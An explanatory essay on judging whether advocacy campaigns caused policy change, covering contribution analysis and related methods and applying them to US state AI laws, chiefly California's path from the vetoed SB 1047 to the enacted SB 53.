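# How to Judge Whether AI Policy Campaigns Changed Anything: Contribution Analysis and Related Methods

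## What it means to say that a campaign influenced a law

Advocacy evaluation is the study of whether organised efforts to change a decision by a government or institution had any effect. Advocacy includes the work of companies as well as non-profits, such as a firm sending lobbyists to a governor's office or a charity collecting signatures. The recurring difficulty is that many actors try to influence the same decision at once, and nobody can rerun the year without one of them to see whether the decision would have been different.

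The problem is now common with laws on artificial intelligence (AI). US state legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills, including frontier AI bills, which put duties on the developers of the most capable models. Companies, safety groups and funders all claim some credit for the bills that passed.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires developers of advanced AI models to disclose how they manage safety and to report serious incidents. *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), published that day by Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's co-sponsors, describes the law as the end of a multi-year campaign led by State Senator Scott Wiener, the group itself and two other non-profits, Encode and Secure AI Project. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, told Politico in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026)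 that the company had been particularly successful in shaping the law through the governor. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that OpenAI had worked consistently to weaken it. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one stakeholder had engineered the governor's decisions.

These people disagree less than it first appears. Economic Security California Action was claiming credit for the law's existence, while Lehane was claiming credit for its contents. He said that states like California were going to regulate anyway, and that the open question was what kind of regulation they would choose. Both could be right, and Calvin was complaining about roughly the same influence that Lehane boasted of. A claim of influence is too vague to check until it specifies an outcome and a role. A contribution claim specifies both, by stating that an effort was one of the causes of a particular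 outcome and what role it played.

### Contribution, attribution and the counterfactual

Someone who asks whether a campaign influenced a law may want to know whether the campaign played any part (contribution), how much of the outcome is due to it (attribution), or whether the outcome would have come without it. What would have happened without the campaign is called the counterfactual. BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, likewise lists "how much" and "how" as separate questions. Usage varies, however, and TASO's *Contribution Analysis*, a guide for evaluators in higher education, uses "attribution" to mean the whole problem of tying results to a programme.

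The three answers can come apart, and the reason lies in how causes combine.

### Causes that work together

A cause is necessary if the outcome could not have happened without it, and sufficient if it is enough to bring the outcome about. Most of what people call causes are neither. In the standard example, from the philosopher Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965), experts say that a short circuit caused a house fire. They know the short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. They also know it was not sufficient, because the house would not have burned if nothing flammable had been nearby or if there had been a sprinkler in the right spot.

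Mackie answered that such a cause is one working part of a larger set. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, describes it as "an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition". Evaluators call the larger set a causal package, meaning causes that together were enough for the outcome, though none was enough alone. Stern, Stame and colleagues (2012), in *Broadening the Range of Designs and Methods for Impact Evaluations*, a study for the British government's aid department, concluded that most development programmes work in combination with other factors. John Mayne, who originated contribution analysis, argued that many programmes are contributory causes of this kind, and presented his method as a way to confirm that a programme was one.

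In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, a bill needs 51 votes to pass, and 45 members will vote for it whatever happens. Three groups campaign for the bill, and each wins over the same number of the remaining members, with no overlap. The results for three possible values of that number are below.

| Members each group wins over | All three groups campaign | One group stays home | Only one group campaigns |
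|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 votes, passes | 49 votes, fails | 47 votes, fails |
| 4 | 57 votes, passes | 53 votes, passes | 49 votes, fails |
| 10 | 75 votes, passes | 65 votes, passes | 55 votes, passes |

If each group wins over two members, every group is necessary but none is sufficient, and each can truthfully say that there would be no law without it. If each wins over ten, the outcome is overdetermined, meaning that there were more causes than it needed. The bill would still have passed if any one or two of the groups had not campaigned, but if none of them had, it would have received 45 votes and failed.

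Shares of credit worked out by subtraction need not add up to 100%. In the two-member case, each group made the whole difference, so the shares add up to 300%. In the ten-member case, no group made any difference, so they add up to zero. Formulas for dividing credit exist, but they add a convention about fairness to the facts of the vote. By Strevens's definition, every group in every row was a cause, so a campaign can contribute to a law that would have passed without it.

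Suppose a fourth group held a rally and won over nobody. The bill would have passed without it, just as it would have passed without any one of the other groups in the ten-member case. An evaluator therefore can't use the counterfactual alone to distinguish an ineffective group from an effective but redundant one. The evaluator also has to find out whether members changed their minds after dealing with each group. Here, ten did after dealing with an effective group, and none did after dealing with the fourth.

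The passage of Illinois's SB 315 in 2026 was close to overdetermined. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and pay for annual independent audits. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both supported the bill, the advocacy group Secure AI helped to shape it, and only five senators voted against it. The House vote was 110–0, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Supporters soon sought credit for the law. In a statement that the bill's sponsor published in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Anthropic described itself as the first AI lab to back the bill. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*,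 counted the law as momentum for "reverse federalism", OpenAI's term for states passing matching laws until they amount to a national standard.

With margins like those, losing any one backer would have been very unlikely to sink the bill on the floor. But the bargaining came earlier, and a group whose support isn't needed to pass a bill can still be decisive in shaping its text. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, reported that the Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, first carried a stricter bill with child-protection duties for chatbots, and moved to SB 315 after closed-door talks had produced "recommendations and red lines".

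### What a campaign can change

So a claim of influence needs to specify which outcome it is about. The earliest outcome is the agenda, meaning which problems legislators take up and which bills reach a vote. Moore reported that Illinois senators heard nearly four dozen AI bills over two hearings and then brought forward a package of eight. Most of the sorting therefore happened before any floor vote. The next outcomes are a bill's wording and then its passage.

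Delaying or defeating a bill is also an outcome, and often the one that matters to its opponents. Newsom vetoed SB 53's stricter predecessor in 2024, partly at the urging of OpenAI lobbyists, according to Politico. In 2025 the US Senate struck out a proposed ban on state AI laws. Such wins are hard to evaluate because the evaluator must first show that the blocked measure would otherwise have become law.

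Implementation comes last and gets the least attention. A campaign that won the Illinois audit duty in 2026 could still lose most of the duty's value at this stage. The audits begin only in 2028, and *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains how much is still undecided. Auditors will check whether a developer follows its own published framework, but several developers' existing frameworks contain commitments too vague to audit. State agencies could help by issuing guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

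A bill can also keep its number and title but lose its content before anyone signs it. The vote on passage is public, but few people follow the amendments that remove content clause by clause. Opponents who cannot stop a bill have good reason to shrink it. Its sponsors need votes and a signature, and after years of work they will often give up a provision rather than lose the bill.

Amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and narrowed the incidents that developers must report, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In New York, negotiators removed an audit requirement from the state's frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, after the legislature had passed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Dougherty describes the New York law as still requiring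 a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, so accounts differ on how much of the requirement was removed. An evaluator who looked only at passage would count both laws as complete successes for their sponsors.

The cuts alone are not evidence of who caused them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that the California bill grew weaker after lobbying by the tech industry. That order of events doesn't establish the cause, since the sponsors may have made the cuts because of the lobbyists, the governor's office, or their own doubts about a clause.

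### Writing down the steps

To connect an effort with one of these outcomes, evaluators begin with a theory of change, which states the steps and assumptions by which the effort is meant to produce the outcome. Part of the SB 53 campaign can serve as an example. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Encode was a main force behind a coalition of more than 20 groups that wrote to Newsom in support of the bill. A theory of change for that letter, offered here as an illustration and not as Encode's own plan, might have these steps. Encode recruits groups to sign the letter. The governor's staff read it and conclude that support is broad. Signing the bill now looks safer than vetoing it, so the governor signs the bill.

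Each step leads to the next only if an assumption holds, and that assumption could be false. For example, nobody senior may have read the letter. The TASO guide separates results that a programme controls directly from those it influences directly and those it influences only indirectly, and the chain weakens in that order. Encode controlled its own recruiting and could directly influence the other groups, and perhaps a staff member, but it could influence the signature only indirectly.

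A rival explanation, meaning a different account of the same outcome, is that the amendments had already removed what companies most disliked and Newsom would have signed without the letter. Anthropic supported the bill and Meta welcomed the law, but both facts are equally consistent with the letter having helped, so we can't use them to tell which account is right. An email from the governor's office discussing the letter might help us tell.

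### Why randomised trials rarely fit

In medicine, researchers usually estimate a counterfactual with a randomised trial, in which they give a treatment to some people at random, withhold it from others and compare the averages. A campaign for one law has no averages to compare, because there is only one legislature and one vote. Splitting the legislators into two halves and lobbying only one does not help much, since members talk to each other and the campaign will reach the other half too. Few lobbyists would be willing to choose at random whether to lobby a legislator with a swing vote. Even in foreign aid, where there are many villages and clinics to compare, Stern and colleagues reported that designs that were mainly experimental and statistical suited only a small proportion of the department's programmes.

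Without random assignment, comparisons can make influence look larger or smaller than it is. Kalla and Broockman describe this problem for political donations in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. If groups give to legislators who already agree with them, recipients will treat donors well for reasons other than the money. A real effect can also be hidden if groups give mostly to doubtful legislators, because the recipients were less friendly to begin with.

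The researchers got round this by randomising one small step. CREDO Action, a liberal American campaigning group, wanted members of the House of Representatives to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. In the summer of 2013 it asked for meetings with 191 House offices, all of the same party, whose members had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district, about a dozen CREDO members who had given money to political campaigns had agreed to attend. The researchers sorted the offices into blocks of three with similar records and picked one office in each block at random. That office received an email about a meeting with "local campaign donors". The others received the same email, except that it called the attendees "local constituents", though they were donors too.

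Of the 64 offices that read about donors, 8 (12.5%) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 3 of the other 127 (2.4%). If the donor label had made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about six times in a thousand, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the counts are so small. The label seems to have had much less effect on whether offices offered a meeting with anyone at all. In the donor condition 48.4% did, compared with 43.3% in the other, a gap that chance could easily explain.

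The experiment offers little evidence about whether the meetings affected legislative outcomes, as Kalla and Broockman acknowledge. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal shares across the two conditions, and several of them came from offices that had never answered the meeting request. The House never voted on the bill. Kalla and Broockman also could not establish why the donor label increased access. Staff may have hoped for future donations, or may have thought donors were better informed or more committed. In a theory of change for lobbying, the experiment supports the link from money to access but does not test the link from access to law.

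Counting what lobbyists do does not show how much they influenced a law, because extensive lobbying may have a large effect or very little. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms by which the AI industry can bend regulation to its interests and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They call the study descriptive and say that it does not seek to measure the extent of capture.

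For single laws, then, evaluators mostly work with other methods, which suit different questions and need different evidence.

| Method | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution analysis | Was the effort one of the causes, given everything else that was going on? | A theory of change, evidence on each step, evidence on rival explanations |
| Process tracing | Which explanation of this one case fits the traces? | Dated drafts, emails, minutes and interviews that would look different under a rival |
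| Outcome harvesting | What has changed, and who helped to change it? | Specific changes, checked with independent informants |
| Preference attainment | How close is the final text to what each group asked for? | Groups' stated positions, successive drafts, the final text |
| Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) | Which combinations of conditions go with the outcome? | A moderate number of cases, coded alike |
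| Developmental evaluation | What should the campaign change while it is still running? | Quick, regular feedback on decisions and results |

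## Contribution analysis and its record on earlier campaigns

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, proposed contribution analysis in 1999 to help managers of public programmes turn performance figures, such as the number of people who used a service, into a reasoned account of what a programme had achieved. *Addressing attribution through contribution analysis* (Mayne 2001) laid out the method in steps. *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire 2026), a review of 53 publications, reports that at that time Mayne still argued that comparisons with a control group were the better way to establish causes. He later gave up that view. From 2008 he presented the method as a way to evaluate complex programmes for which an experiment is impractical, and from 2012 he based it on causal packages.

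Evaluators were slow to take up contribution analysis. *Contribution Analysis Applied* (Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire, 2010) found much discussion of the method but few studies that had used it. *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work* (Kane, Levine and colleagues, 2017), a brief for the Center for Evaluation Innovation, adapted the method to advocacy and described five cases from US state and national policy.

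### The steps, and where a claim can fail

The evaluator builds a theory of change, tests it and competing explanations against evidence, and revises the account until the contribution claim is credible or has failed.

| Step | What the evaluator produces | What would make the claim fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set out the cause-and-effect question | A specific question about one outcome in one period | The outcome never happened, or the question is too broad for any evidence to answer |
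| 2. Develop the theory of change and its rivals | A chain of steps, the assumption behind each, and a list of other possible explanations | No believable route leads from the campaign to the outcome |
| 3. Gather existing evidence | Evidence for and against each link, at first from people close to the campaign | The campaign never did what it planned, or the decision came first |
| 4. Assemble the claim and challenge it | A draft account of what happened, with its weak points marked | A rival explains the evidence and leaves the campaign nothing to do |
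| 5. Seek more evidence | Interviews and documents that bear on the weak links and the main rivals | The new evidence contradicts a link that the claim needs |
| 6. Revise the account | A final claim, with the evidence on both sides | The links that survive do not reach the outcome |

Evaluators often repeat steps 4 to 6. Kane and colleagues add a seventh step, after the evaluators have judged the claim, in which the campaigners use the findings to plan their next work. Nielsen and Lemire trace that idea to a 2012 article by Wimbush and colleagues about public services.

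### Choosing the question

One case in the brief was the Modernizing Foreign Assistance Network (MFAN), a coalition that wanted to reform American foreign aid. The evaluators studied its work from 2008 to 2016 on four policy outcomes. The best known was PPD-6, a presidential directive on global development that Barack Obama signed in 2010. The others were a transparency law for foreign aid, an attempt in Congress to rewrite the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, and a government initiative to send more aid directly to local organisations.

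In slides about the brief, Kane and Levine (2018) ask separately how and to what extent MFAN contributed to the directive's issuance, its content, and the key changes that followed from it. The first two questions separate the directive's existence from its contents, a distinction that also applies to the competing claims about SB 53.

Funders often start with a much vaguer question. In *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*, Hopkins (2021) drew on five advocacy evaluations by the consultancy Itad and gave "what is the influence of our work?" as an example of a question too broad to use. She also warned that the method can't answer questions about return on investment.

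Critics see contribution analysis's failure to estimate the size of effects as a serious gap, since a funder comparing two grants wants to know how much each achieved. Ton, Mayne and colleagues (2019), in *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects*, accepted that funders have good reason to ask, but replied that it is unreasonable to credit one part of a causal package with the whole result. They suggested ranking the contributors instead. For example, an evaluator might conclude that one investor was the most important financial contributor to a change in a particular country, and explain why. Such a ranking is useful, but a funder can't use it to work out what another $1 million would achieve.

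Pressure to report numbers can also make the evidence worse. *Replace Impact Evaluation with Contribution Analysis* (Ton, 2024) describes Dialogue and Dissent, a Dutch programme that funded advocacy by non-profits. Most of the groups reported counts, such as how many laws had changed or how many publications they had produced. Jelmer Kamstra of the Dutch government's evaluation office said he would have preferred to learn how the advocacy had worked and how the groups had adapted it.

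### Confirmation bias

The theory of change usually comes from the campaigners, who believe that their campaign worked. An evaluator who looks for evidence to support their story will probably find some. Hopkins considered this bias a particular danger at step 5, when everyone is tired and the first draft already reads well. She suggested giving one team member at each workshop the job of challenging colleagues' biased contributions.

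Mayne (2019), in *Revisiting Contribution Analysis*, answered that a robust theory of change protects against bias, and that stakeholders' opinions about the contribution are not central to the claim. The first point depends on how specific the theory is. An illustrative theory for MFAN, not the evaluators' own, is that aid groups that normally lobby separately agree on a list of reforms and take it to the officials drafting the directive, who adopt some of it, and the president signs. One assumption is that the officials saw the list before they had settled the text, which dated drafts could disprove. If the theory were only that MFAN "raised awareness", almost no evidence could count against it.

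Even a specific theory may contain only the causes that the campaigners thought of. To address this, the World Bank evaluation group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* (March 2026) recommends that evaluators first explain how the change came about and only then work out what part the campaign played. Hopkins recommends the same order. In his example, the evaluator first establishes that Country A increased its funding for an issue after Country B, a political competitor, had done the same and was about to host an important event on the issue. The evaluator then asks what the campaigners did, and finds that one of them had published articles urging Country B to host. This order seems a better safeguard than a detailed theory alone, because the evaluator considers other causes before becoming attached to the campaign's account.

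Evaluators who start from the outcome and study only changes that happened miss the campaigns that failed. *What can we learn from qualitative impact evaluations* (Sharma Waddington and colleagues, 2025) reviewed evaluations of lobbying and advocacy and found a clear bias towards reporting outcomes that programmes had achieved and ignoring those they had not. A funder could read ten sound analyses of ten victories, each finding a real contribution, and still not know how often the strategy works.

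### Too many rivals to test

In comments on *Using Contribution Analysis to Explore Potential Causal Linkages*, a blog post by the same four evaluators, Carlisle Levine listed the rival explanations they would normally consider. Other organisations may have persuaded the policymakers, events may have created an opening, or policymakers may have acted on their own initiative. For the directive, this last explanation would mean that Obama's officials wanted it anyway and wrote it from their own ideas.

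A reader of the post objected that such testing is "not so easy, at all". If a programme has six outputs and each could contribute to any of six outcomes, there are 36 possible links. Each link may be present or absent, which gives 2^36 combinations, or about 69 billion. Levine replied that her team treats a campaign's briefings, meetings and events as one package and asks what the package contributed to a single outcome. With one campaign, three rival causes and one outcome, there are four links and only 16 combinations. But the firmest finding is then about the whole package, so a group deciding whether to drop its briefings or its public events may get only a rough sense of which mattered.

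Hopkins wrote that evaluators rarely have the resources to examine more than a handful of rival explanations in any depth. Ton and colleagues acknowledged that evaluators often can't spend as much time on each rival explanation as on the campaign itself. This imbalance favours the campaign, because an explanation that nobody investigated will have less evidence behind it.

Evaluators can use dates alone to rule out a rival explanation if its supposed cause arose only after the change occurred. For the remaining explanations, Ton advises evaluators to concentrate on the parts of the theory that a critical insider or a sceptical outsider is most likely to dispute. Evaluators can also borrow formal tests of evidence from process tracing.

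### What makes a claim credible

By Mayne's account in 2011, which Nielsen and Lemire summarise, an evaluator may infer a contribution when five conditions hold:

- The theory of change is plausible.
- The campaign carried out its activities as planned.
- Evidence confirms the key elements of the theory.
- The evaluator has accounted for other influences.
- The evaluator has disproved the alternative explanations.

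A campaign can meet the first two conditions and still have no effect, like the group in the hypothetical legislature example that held its rally but won over nobody. The second condition also has to be applied loosely to advocacy, because good campaigners change their plans when the politics change. Kane and colleagues dealt with this by drawing up timelines of what advocates did, including meetings, briefings and media work, and matching them to when policy changed.

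The last two conditions look alike, but an influence may operate alongside the campaign, as a friendly committee chair might, while a rival explanation would account for the outcome without it. Mayne's 2019 article gives external causes only a limited role in reaching a contribution claim. That is reasonable for influences that operate alongside the campaign, because one cause in a causal package is no evidence against another, but it is less convincing for rival explanations. If the officials had drafted the whole directive from their own ideas, MFAN's list would have contributed nothing to the text, however many meetings the network had held.

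### The verdict on MFAN

The evaluators drew on extensive surveys and interviews. Ingran, San Martin and Veillette (2017) reported the results on the network's behalf in *MFAN Evaluation Finds Focused, Effective Coalition Shaping Foreign Assistance Policy*. The evaluators' main finding was that MFAN had helped bring the principles of aid reform into the mainstream of the policy debate. They also concluded that members had achieved more together than they would have separately, that the focus on effectiveness had united a divided aid community, and that work with Congress had won support in both parties and led to reform-friendly wording in many aid bills. They noted missed opportunities, particularly over congressional directives and presidential initiatives that still made American aid inflexible.

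This supports a moderate claim about the debate and the wording of bills. The network's summary gives no separate answers to the three questions about PPD-6, so it is weak evidence that MFAN shaped the directive. The conclusion that members achieved more together is counterfactual, and survey respondents could only estimate how they would have done alone.

How the evaluation was arranged is another reason for caution. The Hewlett Foundation, which had supported MFAN for years, commissioned it, and the evaluators worked closely with the network, according to RK Evaluation & Strategies' project page, *William and Flora Hewlett Foundation*. Some closeness is hard to avoid because the method requires access to the advocates, but that closeness makes evidence from outsiders more valuable.

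Outsiders' opinions have problems too. Brookings' *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy* (2016) asked people to rate advocacy groups' influence on legislation, and included a placebo organisation. The ratings distinguished the real groups from the placebo, so they carried some information. But respondents also rated groups on the winning side as more effective than those on the losing side. The winners may have been more effective, or people may have credited them because they had won. Interviews held after a victory are open to the same doubt.

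### When decision-makers are unavailable or unwilling

Levine described another case in which her team had no access to the policymaker who made the decision, and the people they did interview gave conflicting accounts. The team published its analysis and stated that it could not say firmly how the effort had contributed. This was the right conclusion, because the team had no way to choose between the accounts.

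Hopkins had a milder version of the problem in Germany. Her team wanted a member of parliament to verify its findings about a policy change, but coalition talks after an election left parliament unsettled throughout data collection. The team therefore softened some of its findings.

Getting the interview doesn't always help. In a different evaluation, a policymaker told Levine's team that he knew nothing about a children's march that they thought had influenced him. Levine explained that admitting the influence was not in his interest, and the team checked his account with other people who knew what had happened. She may well have been right about him. But if evaluators count a "yes" as evidence of influence and explain away every "no", no answer can count against the claim. They need an independent reason to disbelieve a denial, such as a message from the policymaker's office about the march.

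Evaluators may also withhold sensitive findings from the public. Levine mentioned an advocacy evaluation whose authors at first did not publicise their results because they feared damaging later advocacy on the issue. They released the results only after careful review.

### Uneven practice

Evaluators use the term "contribution analysis" for work that varies widely in thoroughness. Hopkins admitted that her team had not been able to carry out the steps fully or in order. When she asked an audience at a UK Evaluation Society conference in 2019 whether they had managed to do so, nobody raised a hand. She often prefers to say that her work "draws on" the method. The World Bank's evaluation group found in an internal assessment that its evaluators underused contribution analysis or used it inconsistently, which was one reason for the 2026 guidance.

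According to the World Bank, good practice means applying the steps flexibly and repeating them. Its guidance also encourages evaluators to move back and forth between theory and evidence, revising the theory until it explains what happened. This is sensible, but a theory adjusted to fit a set of interviews can't then be tested against those same interviews. Evaluators need the fresh evidence from step 5 to test the revised theory, and Hopkins describes that step as easy to under-resource.

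Others have proposed more detailed standards. The UK Evaluation Society's *Quality of Evidence Rubrics* (2023) has eight criteria for judging how well the evidence in a single case supports a causal claim. Nielsen and Lemire's draft standards would require evaluators to explain why they chose the links they tested, and to test rival explanations systematically and openly. A report that names no rival explanation, or dismisses one without citing evidence, would fail the second requirement, whatever method it claims to use.

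## California: from the vetoed SB 1047 to the enacted SB 53

On 29 September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53. An evaluator who stopped work on the day of the veto would have recorded a failure. This section tests the contribution claim that the campaign for SB 1047, including Wiener's own work on it, was one of the causes of SB 53. To illustrate the method, the test follows the six steps of contribution analysis using only public documents, though a full evaluation would also need interviews.

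### The two bills

SB 1047 was much stricter than SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. According to a July analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the earlier bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a very large model, keep the ability to shut it down and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and created a state board to oversee the rules. A developer whose model caused deaths or serious damage could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

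Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Encode (then Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action had also campaigned for SB 1047. On the day of the veto, they and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund issued a press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), in which they promised further work on AI safety legislation. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a tech trade group, opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and the trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it.

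The legislative dates below come from the bill tracker LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 28 May | The Senate passes an early version, 37–0 |
| 17 June | The governor's working group publishes its final report |
| 8 July | Wiener adds disclosure duties to the bill |
| 16–17 July | An Assembly committee adds audits and other duties |
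| 29 August – 5 September | Late amendments narrow the bill |
| 8 September | Anthropic endorses it |
| 12–13 September | The Assembly passes it 59–7 and the Senate agrees 29–8 |
| 29 September | Newsom signs it |

### How a failed bill could lead to a law

A theory of change for the claim has six links:

1. The campaign gets SB 1047 to Newsom's desk, so he has to accept it or publicly reject it.
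2. Newsom rejects it but promises an alternative, and asks experts to work out what it should contain.
3. The experts recommend duties that overlap with those in SB 1047.
4. Wiener and the sponsors write the recommendations into SB 53, reusing parts of SB 1047.
5. The new bill follows the governor's own report and drops the most disputed duties, so companies resist it less.
6. Newsom signs it.

The first link is documented, and there is good evidence for the second. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that SB 1047 had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, without regard to whether a system was used in high-risk settings. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he committed to finding a way forward, "including legislation and regulation".

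Wiener later told a hearing that this message had established the working group, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). That isn't quite right, since the message contains only a promise to work with experts and no mention of a group. However, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Wiener's office, dates the group to September 2024, after the veto. The group was therefore formed at most two days after the veto, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

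The third link is less certain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued for a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose their risks and outsiders check the disclosures. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, wrote in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) that the group's draft echoed the vetoed bill surprisingly closely. One of the group's three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had lobbied against SB 1047, so the bill's supporters are unlikely to have written the report themselves.

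The resemblance does not prove that the experts took anything from SB 1047. They also drew on the history of the tobacco and energy industries, which could have led them to disclosure and outside checks. If SB 1047 caused Newsom to commission the report, and Wiener used the report to write SB 53, then the campaign contributed to SB 53 whether or not the experts borrowed from the earlier bill.

There is better evidence that Wiener used the report. MultiState described his early version of SB 53 as largely a whistleblower bill, and noted that supporters of AI safety were disappointed by its lack of reporting and audit requirements. Three weeks after the report came out, he added requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents. The US Senate had also just rejected the proposed ban on state AI laws, which may help explain why he amended the bill in July, but not why he chose those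 requirements.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the working group's report as inspirations for SB 53. Two features suggest the influence of SB 1047 in particular. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that Wiener told the hearing was consistent with SB 1047. The report had cited the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower. SB 53 also kept SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The committee connected most other parts of the bill to the report's recommendations, but compared CalCompute only with the version in SB 1047.

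The main evidence for the fifth link is Anthropic's endorsement. Anthropic (2025) wrote that its support followed "careful consideration of the lessons learned" from SB 1047, and contrasted SB 53's disclosure rules with the earlier bill's technical mandates. KQED reported that the company had given SB 1047 only cautious support. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after the last round of cuts, so the cuts may have influenced its decision as much as the change of approach did.

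Other large developers' positions were less clear. At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why they had taken no position, and Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in Transformer, reported that tech companies were less vocal than the year before but were still quietly pushing back.

We know least about why Newsom signed. The California Governor's Office credited his working group in its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), which did not mention SB 1047 and quoted Wiener thanking Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". Yet SB 53 shares the feature Newsom had criticised most in SB 1047. It too selects models by the computing used to train them, and it puts the heaviest duties on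 the richest developers. CalChamber quoted the veto message on this point in its July letter opposing SB 53. Newsom may have minded the scope less once the duties were lighter, or the scope may never have been his main reason for the veto.

### Other explanations for SB 53

Perhaps Newsom wanted a law of his own design and would have gotten one without SB 1047. In 2023 he ordered state agencies to study some AI risks, and in the month before the veto he signed more than a dozen AI bills. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, testified that Newsom's administration also negotiated the final amendments to SB 53.

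Much of this evidence fits the contribution claim equally well. If Newsom developed his design because SB 1047 had reached his desk, then the design is the second link in the theory, not a rival explanation. The evidence would count against the claim only if it showed that he planned a law on frontier developers before the pressure from SB 1047 began. Neither the 2023 order nor the bills he signed in 2024 amount to such a plan, because the order concerned threats to the state's infrastructure and the bills dealt with what he called specific, known risks.

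Another possibility is that companies accepted SB 53 because it required little that they weren't already doing. Encode AI (2025) promoted the bill as a way to put the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that his company already did the testing and disclosure the bill required. Anthropic also published its own proposal for transparency rules on 7 July, the day before Wiener's amendments, and the Assembly committee took a revenue threshold from it the following week.

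The voluntary commitments probably explain much of why resistance was weaker than in 2024, and perhaps why the bill relied on disclosure. They don't explain why California had a bill for companies to accept, so they look like another part of the causal package, alongside the earlier campaign.

The last rival explanation is that any legislature would have acted by then. MultiState was tracking 1,071 AI bills across the 50 states in 2025, and New York's legislature had passed its own frontier AI bill in June. Even CalChamber (2024), while thanking Newsom for the veto, called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" and expected work on new standards the next year. New York is a poor test of what would have happened without SB 1047, though, because the two bills shared important features, including independent audits, and may have been connected.

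This rival explanation still has some force. Wiener and the sponsors were committed to the issue and might have brought a first bill in 2025 if they had not brought one in 2024. The early version of SB 53 gives some idea of what they would have proposed without the governor's report, and it was much thinner than the final law. But Wiener may have kept it thin on purpose while he waited for the report, so the comparison is only suggestive. California would quite possibly have passed some frontier AI law eventually, though it is less likely that it would have passed this one in September 2025.

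### Did industry narrow the text?

The second claim, compatible with the first, is that industry opponents helped cause the cuts to SB 53 between mid-July and 5 September 2025.

When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) examined the bill again on 11 September, its analysis listed 13 changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Besides the tenfold cut in the maximum penalty, the changes removed independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and moved companies' assessments of internally used models from public reports to confidential ones.

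This evidence is unusually direct because legislative staff recorded a reason for the changes while the legislature was still considering the bill. The committee's two analyses also let readers compare what CalChamber and its allies requested in July with what they got. The table covers nine of their requests.

| Request in July | Result in September |
|---|---|
| Stop the attorney general from redefining which developers the bill covers | Granted; a state department can only recommend changes to the Legislature |
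| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower protections | Granted |
| Simplify the overlapping definitions of risk | Largely granted |
| Exclude risks from publicly available information | Granted, if the information is in much the same form elsewhere |
| Let companies use their existing model reports to meet the disclosure duty | Granted |
| Define the bill's scope by a model's risk, not the developer's size | Refused; the revenue threshold rose |
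| Give companies 60 days to correct violations | Refused |
| Allow more flexibility than 15 days for reporting incidents | Refused |
| Make clear that developers are not responsible for models that others modify | Refused |

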